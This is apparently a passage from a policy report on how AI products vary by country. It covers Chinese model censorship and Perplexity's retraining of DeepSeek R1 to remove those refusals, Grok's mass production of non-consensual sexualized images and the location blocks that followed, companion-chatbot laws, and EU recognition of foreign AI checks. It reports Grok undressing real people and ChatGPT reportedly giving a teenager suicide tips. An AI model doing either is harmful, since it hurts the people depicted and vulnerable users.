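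The company can also train separate weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, so that the Italian version declines without an instruction in each conversation. Trained behavior is often harder for users to override, and it remains in any copy of the weights. But training is poorly suited to a ban that ends after two weeks. It also costs more, must be repeated for each new model, and can make the model evasive about related subjects.

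An instruction and a filter would be a sensible way for a company to meet the Italian ban. For the Chinese standard, it would also need to train the model to comply, if the pass marks do apply to unfiltered output.

### Restrictions that travel with the weights

Chinese developers have published the weights of many models, so anyone can download and run them. A downloaded model still has the refusals it was trained to give, but not the filters that run on the developer's servers.

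In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and several American ones from OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gap persisted when the questions were in English, so the language of the questions does not explain it.

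Developers have since replaced most of these models. Comparing refusal rates also can't show what caused a refusal. The developer may have deliberately trained the model to refuse, the model may have learned to refuse from already censored Chinese internet text, or a filter may have produced the refusal.

In *R1dacted* (2025), Ali Naseh and colleagues assembled a large set of politically sensitive prompts that DeepSeek's R1 declined and other models answered. They also found this behavior in copies of R1 that ran outside DeepSeek's service, so at least part of the restriction is in the model's weights. Someone who runs R1 on her own computer in Nairobi encounters the restriction, although Chinese law does not cover her and Kenyan law does not require it.

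The cost comparison used earlier for worldwide products explains this well enough. A developer could train an unrestricted model for export, but it would have to pay for a second version, and few customers who want help with programming will leave over an evasive answer about Taiwan. The stricter rule therefore spreads to other countries by default, although users there don't benefit from it as they would from a cleaner car.

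People who download a model can remove such a restriction if they have the skill. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Its experts identified about 300 subjects that R1 avoided, and Perplexity trained the model on about 40,000 prompts on those subjects. It reported that the new version answered such questions freely and reasoned about as well as the original. Most people who use an app built on a downloaded model will never learn which model it is, let alone retrain it, so they get its default behavior.

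### For and against local versions

The best argument for local versions is that a country should be able to govern what happens within it. Italian legislators decided that voters should have two weeks without opinion polls before an election. A company in San Francisco has no better claim to decide this for Italians, even if the rule is unwise. A single worldwide version isn't neutral, because it applies its developer's assumptions about privacy, religion or insult in countries that never adopted them. A company with local staff and customers also has to obey local law or leave the country.

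This argument is much weaker where citizens cannot vote out the people who write the rules. The Chinese standard protects the government's image from its own citizens, and a chatbot that meets the standard helps do that. Apple's customers would otherwise use a domestic chatbot with the same restrictions, but Apple's participation puts the filter on more devices, and the filter goes with those phones when they leave the country.

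Local versions of a chatbot can also tell users in different countries different things about the same facts. A driver loses nothing when another country sets a different speed limit, but when two countries prescribe different accounts of a war or a border, their citizens lose some of the shared information they would need to settle the dispute. Withholding an answer does less damage than giving a false one, and it does less still when the user can tell that something has been withheld.

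Once a company can withhold polls in Italy, it can no longer tell another government that withholding something else is technically impossible. OpenAI's published limits are meant to give it a different reason to refuse, but the company will have to invoke them against governments that are also its customers.

Governments could agree to put "obey local traffic law" into a common vehicle regulation because hardly anyone objects to cars keeping left in England. A similar clause for chatbots would require a granting authority in Canada, for example, to certify that a product censors correctly for Chinese users, which Canada seems very unlikely to accept.

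## Grok's image editing: a feature blocked country by country

After users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made huge numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people, the company set one limit for everybody and another only for people in certain countries. Yet a worldwide rule ought to be easier to set for these pictures than for political answers, because governments that disagree about history and elections mostly agree that nobody should make them.

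Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and X users can call on it in replies to other people's posts. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to edit photographs of women to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the results publicly in the same thread as the original picture.

The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women (Computer Weekly, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualized images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, but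 much of the dispute was about images such as fake pictures of adults in swimsuits, which may not be illegal.

### Two weeks in January

X first held its users responsible. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 8 January, xAI said it was restricting image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it fixed its safeguards. It answered questions from Reuters with what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies" (reprinted in BHRRC's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*).

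Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, using a 2020 regulation on private online services. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access To Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

Malaysia blocked Grok the next day. Its regulator, the MCMC, had demanded safeguards, and X had answered on 7 and 9 January by pointing mainly to its tools for reporting bad content. The MCMC objected that reporting does not address the risks in how Grok is designed and operated. It would keep the block until X had effective safeguards, particularly for women and children, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026).

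On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI on 13 January, and X announced new restrictions the day after.

### One limit for everyone, another for some

| Restriction | Where in the product | Which users |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Grok's account on X | All |
| No editing of photos to show real people in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | All, including subscribers |
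| No generating of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | Grok's account and the Grok feature inside X | Those in countries where it is illegal |

Some reports merged the last two. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the editing ban as local. But X's statement, as DW quotes it, puts a geographic limit only on generation, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also treats the editing ban as worldwide.

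Editing starts from a supplied photograph, so it works on anyone who has posted one. Generating a likeness from a written description works best for people the model has already learned to depict, who are mostly famous. The worldwide ban on editing therefore covered the practice that had hurt private individuals most, while the local ban on generation probably mattered more to actors and politicians.

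X had to decide for itself where such images were illegal. Few laws mention bikinis, so X had to interpret each country's rules on intimate or indecent images. TechSpot (2026) names the United Kingdom as one place where the block applied.

### How a location block works

Every request to Grok arrives with an internet address. The company can look up the address's country in a database and check it against a list of countries where the feature must be off. A subscriber's payment card provides some further evidence of the country. If the country is on the list, the system has to determine whether the request is for a forbidden picture, which means recognizing both a real person and revealing clothing.

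If the lookup places 95% of users correctly and the second step recognizes 80% of forbidden requests, together they stop 76% of those requests (0.95 × 0.80). Users with a virtual private network will get through more often.

A government's block is much cruder than a company's. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off all access to Grok, including for uses such as homework help. X could turn off one function and leave the rest, but it had to do so everywhere users could reach that function.

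### Whether the limits held

According to TechSpot, the first restriction, the subscribers-only rule of 8 January, stopped free users only when they asked Grok for edits in a public reply. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in X's app. The separate Grok app had not changed.

On the afternoon of 15 January, a day after the second announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still click on a picture, choose the edit button and type a request. This shows a gap in the subscription rule, but not that Grok would still undress someone, and X may not have finished making the changes. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reported a more serious failure, in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users told it that the subjects had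 not consented. Locating users accurately doesn't help if the system fails to recognize a forbidden request.

Ofcom ran its own tests in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It has not published a finding on whether Grok's restrictions worked.

### How access came back, and what the investigations found

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, twelve days after blocking it. Officials had met X two days earlier, and X had confirmed that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reports that the MCMC called these "initial confirmations" and said it would keep monitoring. The MCMC did not announce any test of its own. This resembles American self-certification of cars, though the MCMC had far less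 of a written standard to check against.

Indonesia kept Grok blocked for longer. On 27 January it was still waiting for X to confirm that the company had met the government's requirements, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). Indonesia restored access conditionally at the start of February.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them beforehand, as the law requires (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material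 as a low risk.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had ruled that X broke the law over Grok. In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but this problem, which X then corrected, was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X, and hoped to publish an update before the end of the year.

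Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. X's January restrictions on editing images to undress people likewise applied to Grok's account and Grok inside X, but not to the separate app.

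A location block can also make it harder for a regulator to act. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only while the site is still in breach. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) points out that a service that blocks British users may no longer be in breach, though it could easily let them back in. Ofcom suggested that Parliament allow courts to issue orders in advance in such cases.

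### A user in Ohio, a woman in Leeds, viewers in Dublin

A location block on making pictures depends on where the user is. Suppose that in December 2026 a man in Ohio uses Grok to make a realistic nude picture of a woman who lives in Leeds. He posts it on X, and her colleagues in Dublin see it.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing such a picture of an adult without her consent, but not making it. A block that followed this law alone would let the man make the picture. Once he posts it, he commits an offence and the woman can ask X to remove it, but her colleagues will have seen it by the time X has to act. American and British rules now give platforms 48 hours to remove such pictures, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

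On 6 February 2026, Britain made it an offence to create or request such a picture. The law would clearly cover the man if he lived in Leeds, but British police would find it hard to reach him in Ohio. The Online Safety Act also applies to X, but it mainly requires platforms to keep illegal pictures from people in Britain. X could hide the post from British users while everyone in the Dublin office still saw it. Data protection law may help the woman most, because it concerns the person whose data a company uses. In February, the British privacy regulator began investigating whether X and xAI had processed such data lawfully.

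In Ireland, as in the rest of the EU, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned selling or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If Grok refuses such requests from users in Europe, it is still unclear whether the ban covers a picture made in Ohio and viewed in the EU. The Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output "is used in the Union", but no court has decided whether looking at a post counts as using the output. The DSA requires X to act against illegal pictures in the EU but sets no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out.

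If the picture instead shows the woman in a bikini, the new EU ban probably doesn't apply, because it covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. X's own worldwide ban on editing would then be stricter than the law in Dublin.

Regional variants work better for cars because the car, its driver and the people it might hit are all in the same place. A car that follows French law only while in France still protects everyone on French roads. But if countries with a third of X's users forbid these pictures, and users choose their targets without regard to borders, even a perfect location block prevents only a third of the pictures of any woman, whether or not she lives in one of those countries. In practice, many users pick classmates, colleagues or former partners, who tend to live nearby, so a perfect block would prevent more than a third of the pictures of women in the countries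 that impose it.

X could instead apply the law of the place where the pictured person lives, but only by identifying her from her face and finding out her address, which would itself be a serious intrusion. The practical choices are to stop everyone from making the picture or to track down copies after it has been made.

### What moved the company

The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok and before any of the formal investigations described here, so lost access cannot explain it. Publicity and Ofcom's letter are possible explanations. The second restriction came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened a case that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Kurtenbach also reports an investigation in California. So much happened in one week that the dates cannot show which of these pressures led to the second restriction.

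The content of the restrictions is better evidence. X limited generation only where it was illegal, as a company following the law would. It limited editing everywhere, although Malaysia had asked only for compliance with Malaysian law and Ofcom can only enforce duties toward people in Britain. Public anger over photographs of ordinary women seems the most likely reason for the worldwide limit, though the threat of losing access to Britain may have sped it up. Another possible reason is that Grok's account posts its pictures publicly, so a picture edited in Brazil may be seen in London, but this applies equally to generated pictures, which X did not restrict in many countries.

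### Whose law a worldwide ban applies

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and promised action against accounts that broke its rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk maintained that Grok refuses illegal requests, and accused critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship". Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* attributes that remark to a BBC report.

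Grok's account made the picture and then published it, so xAI and X could have refused at either point. The argument that the user is to blame still has some merit, since nobody prosecutes the maker of a paintbrush for what someone paints, but a paintbrush maker has no chance to refuse.

The free-speech objection has more force against a worldwide ban. In a country that protects satire, a cartoonist may lawfully show a minister in swimming trunks. If X forbids this everywhere because of British or Malaysian law, the cartoonist loses a freedom she has at home. Malaysia's complaint also covered "indecent" and "grossly offensive" images, and few people elsewhere would want its regulator to define those words for them. X's editing ban has this fault to a small degree, because it applies even when the person pictured has agreed. A swimwear shop, for example, can't use Grok's account to alter a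 picture of its own model.

The objection is weak for sexual images made without consent. The American, British and EU laws in the Leeds example penalize different acts, but they all depend on whether the person consented, so a worldwide ban on those images would impose little that the three don't already share. Applying only the law of the user's country also imposes a law on someone, because the woman in Leeds then depends on what Ohio allows. Germany had the same worry in the Cassis de Dijon case, that the country with the laxest law would set the standard for the others.

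Even a uniform ban at X would not affect most of the trade. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 46 women and four men. They found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), the EU's new ban requires sellers of AI systems to build in adequate safeguards. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites a day after the ban took effect.

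## Companion chatbots: one behavior that satisfies the strictest law

Companion chatbots act as a user's friend, partner or confidant. Some of the laws on them differ only in degree, as speed limits do, so a single worldwide behavior looks more practical here than it did for political answers. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. China requires one every two hours about the time spent. A company that reminds everyone every two hours can satisfy both if it words the reminder carefully and measures the interval correctly. Other duties in the same laws are much harder to combine.

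### Three laws side by side

California's law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026, and its text appears in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). New York passed its law as part of a state budget, according to WSHU (2025), and it took effect in November 2025. China's measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. The China column below relies on a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

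| | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) | China (2026 measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Systems that simulate a lasting relationship | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction |
| Notice that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start of the day's first conversation | For everyone, and again if a user seems dependent |
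| Regular reminder | Every three hours, for known minors: take a break, this is an AI | Every three hours, for everyone: this is not a human | Every two hours, for everyone: watch the time |
| User mentions suicide | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Help the user and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Extra rules for minors | Measures against sexual content | None | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under fourteen; a special mode for minors |

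The laws define companion chatbots differently. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) counts a chatbot as a companion only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could avoid the New York law by removing the unprompted questions, but its chatbot might still count as a companion in California. China exempts work assistants and question-answering services if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

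The penalties differ too. A Californian injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. China's measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to shut down the service.

### A six-hour session

Suppose a sixteen-year-old, whose age the company knows, talks to a companion chatbot from noon to 6 p.m. without a pause.

| Rule | Scheduled notices before 6 p.m. |
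|---|---|
| SB 243 | 3 p.m. |
| New York | Noon and 3 p.m. |
| China | 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. |
| One two-hour timer, with an opening notice | Noon, 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. |

The timer never leaves a gap of more than two hours, so it also meets both three-hour rules. In general, the shortest interval satisfies every law that sets a maximum.

The wording needs more care than the timing. China requires a reminder about time spent. New York requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026). SB 243 requires a suggestion to take a break. One message can meet all three requirements: "You have been chatting for two hours. This is an AI, not a human. Consider taking a break." China's earlier draft, which Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) describes, also called for a break,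 but the final text only requires a reminder to watch the time.

The uniform timer also sends reminders to users who wouldn't get them under some of the laws. An early version of SB 243 would have required the opening notice and the three-hour reminder for all users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law kept the reminder only for known minors. An adult in Los Angeles would therefore get a reminder every two hours because of a Chinese rule, even though California's legislature dropped a milder rule for adults.

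### When the clock restarts

All three reminder rules apply to continuing or continuous use, and none defines how long a pause must be to end it. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads SB 243 as referring to three hours of continuous use.

A user who chats for an hour and fifty minutes and then leaves for ten minutes, three times between noon and 6 p.m., has chatted for five and a half hours. If a ten-minute pause restarts the clock, she is due no reminders after the opening notice in any of the three places. If it doesn't, she should get about as many as the teenager who never stopped.

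A company can avoid this question by scheduling each reminder two hours after the last one, without stopping the clock for pauses. Time spent chatting can't exceed the time that has passed, so nobody chats for more than two hours without a reminder. The company should keep one clock for each user's account, because otherwise users could restart it by switching characters. The drawback is that some users will see a reminder just after they return from a break.

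An early reminder clearly counts in California and New York, which require one "at least" every three hours. The Chinese measures tie the reminder to the moment when continuous use passes two hours, so a strict official there might not accept one that came forty minutes earlier.

### California's one-hour limit

A newer California law makes the reminder much less important for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). From July 2027, each company must by default limit users under eighteen to one hour per session and two hours per day across all its companion chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can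 change these settings.

The sixteen-year-old's session would then end at 1 p.m., before any two-hour timer went off. Meeting the strictest rule would still satisfy the others, since a chatbot that stops after an hour breaks no rule about reminders. But a time limit is a much greater burden on the company and its users than a line of text. If the company applied it worldwide, a seventeen-year-old in Munich would lose access after two hours a day because of a California law, unless a parent linked an account and changed the setting.

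When a parent lifts the limit, California still requires usage reminders and a notice that the child is talking to an AI, with the notice repeated "periodically" in long conversations. The law sets no interval for either, so a company can't be sure that two hours is short enough.

SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour reminder in SB 243. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* records that TechNet, a trade group, had complained that the two laws overlap. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, the state will require no break reminder for minors between January and July 2027. A company with one worldwide timer would still remind them during those months, an advantage of uniform behavior that a comparison of costs leaves out.

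### Asking how old the user is

To protect minors, a company must either know which users are minors or treat everyone as one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second companion law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any AI system that holds a conversation and lists twelve features that minors must not encounter, including flattery, claims to be human and encouragement to keep secrets. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts twelve states that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026.

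Most companion laws protect minors only where the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is one, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. New York's new law instead lets a company offer the listed features only to users it has verified are adults, and a user's own claim doesn't count. The company must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information immediately after the check.

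China, by contrast, requires users to register and give their age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact. New York excuses a company from deleting information only where state or federal law requires the company to keep it, so a duty to keep it under Chinese law would not count. A single worldwide data policy therefore can't satisfy both. A company can comply with both by handling the data separately, because New York's law doesn't apply to users physically outside the state and China's measures cover only services to the public in China.

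New York's deletion rule covers information "collected for the purpose of determining" whether someone is a minor, which would include a passport scan. It is unclear whether the rule also covers the result of the check. If it does, the company has to check the same adult again at every visit.

A company could avoid the age check in both American states by treating every user as a child. SB 1119 expressly allows this, and under New York's law a company doesn't need to verify ages if it offers the banned features to no one. But adults in California would face the one-hour sessions and the daily limit unless the company actually knew that they were adults, and few companies are likely to accept that. Treating everyone as a child would not help in China, where the company has to collect the registration details anyway.

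### What the chatbot may remember

On Monday a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide. On Tuesday she mentions that she is giving away her favorite things. The second message alone could be about tidying a bedroom, but together with the first it is a warning sign.

SB 1119 requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default for children, but it exempts information needed for the child's safety. A chatbot in California can therefore connect the two messages. New York's new law bars a chatbot from using what a minor revealed about her health, well-being or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session, and it has no safety exception. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and a court might read a safety exception into it, but a cautious company would keep its chatbot from using the earlier message.

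Forgetting is legal in both states, so it satisfies the stricter law, but it is the worse choice for the girl. A company that adopted New York's rule nationwide would give children in California less protection than California law allows.

New York and China may even contradict each other on what a chatbot should tell a distressed teenager. When a company in China notices extreme swings in a user's mood, its chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. New York forbids unprompted questions or remarks about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. Suppose a boy asks for help with an essay in increasingly frantic messages but never mentions how he feels. China's rule would have the chatbot comfort him, while New York's seems to require it to stick to the essay. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told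 LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and the prohibited behavior is unclear. A prosecutor probably wouldn't pursue a company over a kind word, but the company can't base its compliance policy on that assumption.

### Calling a parent

If a user in China, adult or child, clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. New York's 2025 law requires a referral to a crisis service such as the 988 telephone line but does not require the company to contact anyone else (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025).

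SB 1119 lies between the two. When a child is in credible and imminent danger, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so could expose the child to serious harm. When a company learns that a child has seriously hurt herself because of the conversations, it must also tell a parent, if practicable, and keep the records for at least three years.

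A worldwide policy of always calling the user's emergency contact would satisfy China's rule, but it would fail a child who writes that her father beats her. In California, the company should offer her the crisis line instead. In China, it could call an emergency contact if she has named someone other than her father. If he is her only contact, the Chinese rule appears to require the call that California's exception is meant to prevent.

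For adults, the difficulty is confidentiality. Someone may confide in a chatbot because she doesn't want her family to know, and she may stop if she expects it to call her brother. The Chinese measures also require companies to protect users' privacy and bar them from giving conversations to third parties, with exceptions for legal duties and consent. A company can follow both rules by telling the brother that she needs help without showing him what she wrote, though he would still learn the most private part.

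### What companies changed

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, two months before California enacted SB 243. In December 2024, Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, announced a notice that would appear after an hour of use. In November 2025, it barred everyone under eighteen from open-ended chats. Both companies announced these changes for their services generally rather than for one state.

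Both companies' first reminders came before the laws that require them, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a strict market set the practice for the rest. Character.AI had also faced a lawsuit since October 2024 from the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had died by suicide. Lawsuits have since put pressure on the whole industry. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). As with Waymo's freeway pause, the risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to act in every state.

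A worldwide reminder also may not comply with the law everywhere. In its original message, OpenAI asked users whether it was a good time for a break. If New York's 2025 law covers ChatGPT, that message would not be enough, because it didn't say that users weren't communicating with a human.

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating from users' behavior whether they were under eighteen, but it introduced this later in the EU to account for requirements there. This regional difference fits the laws, which let a company show the same reminder anywhere but not collect the same data everywhere. OpenAI also supported SB 1119, which suggests that it considers even the time limits tolerable, at least in California.

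### Whether reminders help

Legislators assume that long sessions are harmful and that a reminder shortens them or makes them safer. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and more dependence on it. But the researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have chatted longer.

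Online gambling provides a large measurement of a similar reminder. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. They compared 800,000 sessions that used a plain message with 800,000 that used a fuller one, which also told players how unusual such long play was and invited them to reflect on it. Of the players who saw the plain message, 0.67% stopped, compared with 1.39% of those who saw the fuller one. So among 100,000 people who see a reminder, about 700 more might stop with the fuller wording, and nearly 99,000 would continue either way. The effect could be larger or smaller for companion chatbots, but the result suggests that wording matters, which creates a difficulty for a company whose message has to satisfy three legislatures.

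Reminders could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026) that most people who seek out a companion already know it isn't human, and that reminding isolated people of this may deepen their isolation. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens. The argument applies more to New York's notice than to China's, which can mention the time without mentioning what the user is talking to. Combining the two into one message every two hours would remind New Yorkers more often than their law requires that the chatbot isn't human, and would also remind adults in places that don't require it.

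SB 1119 requires companies to test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. It doesn't require them to test whether the reminders help. That is harder to find out when every user gets the reminder, because there is no comparison group. Where no law sets an interval, a company could instead show the reminder to a random half of its adult users and compare how long the two groups stay and how they feel a month later.

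## AI laws that accept another jurisdiction's checks

A company with a companion chatbot has to comply separately with the companion laws of California, New York and China, because none of them treats compliance with another as enough. A few other AI laws do let one jurisdiction rely on another, but hardly anyone has used those provisions yet. They cover testing bodies and incident reports, which governments disagree about less than what a chatbot may tell people.

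### Foreign laboratories under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own system. A company in Chicago can do this just as one in Frankfurt can, so there is no foreign check for the EU to recognize. Outside checks are required mainly for AI inside products that already need one, and for some biometric systems. They are carried out by "notified bodies", which are mostly private testing firms that a member state has designated.

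Article 39 of the AI Act (unrelated to the Article 39 that Tesla used) allows a foreign body to do this work if the EU has an agreement with its home country. The body must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies, such as competence and independence from the companies it assesses, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Under Recital 127, in the Act's preamble, the European Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

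If the EU made an agreement with South Korea under Article 39 of its AI Act, a laboratory in Seoul could test a Korean product against EU rules. The EU would be trusting the laboratory's skill and honesty, but it would still permit the same set of products. Article 39 does not provide for accepting products because they meet South Korea's own AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. If the EU did accept them, it would be permitting everything Korea permits, in addition to what it permits now. It would then have to be confident that the Korean rules protect Europeans as well as its own do, and the attempt to compare American and European cars showed how hard that is to establish.

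No agreement covering the AI Act appears to have been in force in early December 2026, but the EU now has more time to make one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, as expected, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. For AI inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. Without those standards, a foreign laboratory would have had little to test against in August 2026.

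For 18 months, the same regulation lets notified bodies that already assess products such as toys or medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The arrangement will help makers who want an early assessment, but bodies that want to continue afterward must apply for designation under the AI Act.

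### What happened to Switzerland

Switzerland has the most to gain from recognition. Its existing agreement with the EU covers twenty product sectors, which account for 76% of its industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). In most of these sectors the two sides treat their technical rules as equivalent, so a Swiss body can check a product once, under Swiss rules, for both markets.

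The agreement does not cover the AI Act. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) found that the Act affects products containing AI in 12 of the 20 sectors. *Between a rock and a hard place* (August 2026), from the export agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, repeated the warning and added that not every product containing AI will need an outside check.

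A Swiss lift maker can now sell its lifts in both Switzerland and the EU after one Swiss check. If it adds an AI camera to stop the doors from closing on a passenger, it may need a second assessment from August 2028, in which a body in the EU assesses the camera's software. It would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

To avoid this, Switzerland would have to adopt matching rules for AI in products, and the two sides would have to add them to the agreement. A wider package of EU–Swiss treaties, signed in March 2026, would make such updates routine. Swiss law would have to achieve the aim of each new EU law but would not have to copy its text. The package still needs approval from the European Parliament, the Council, the Swiss Parliament and probably Swiss voters. Until then, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), the present agreement stays as it is.

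Matching rules may not be enough to keep recognition, however. When the EU revised its law on medical devices, Switzerland adopted corresponding legislation. But since May 2021 the EU has refused to update their mutual recognition agreement, because the two sides had not settled broader questions about their relationship. Swiss makers of medical devices lost recognition even though nobody had found Swiss rules or laboratories inadequate. Patients are also worse off, because Swiss authorities no longer take part in the EU's joint surveillance of medical devices and find it harder to learn about unsafe ones.

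Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may avoid this problem by applying the AI Act itself. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's market rules to them. But according to the Future of Life Institute, officials were still examining in June 2026 whether to add the Act to the EEA Agreement.

The EU is more willing to recognize equivalence among its own laws than with foreign ones. Regulation 2026/1744 lets the Commission limit a requirement of the AI Act where another EU product law protects people equally well. It also largely exempts machinery from the Act and directs the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery law. Cars were already treated similarly. Relying on another EU law requires much less trust than accepting Korean law, because the EU can amend either text if the protection turns out to be weaker.

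The European checks may also be inadequate. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, which judges the competence of laboratories, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the Act relies on procedures from older product laws that take too little account of risks specific to AI. If they are right, a recognition agreement would save companies money but also extend weak checks to more countries.

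### California's clause for federal rules

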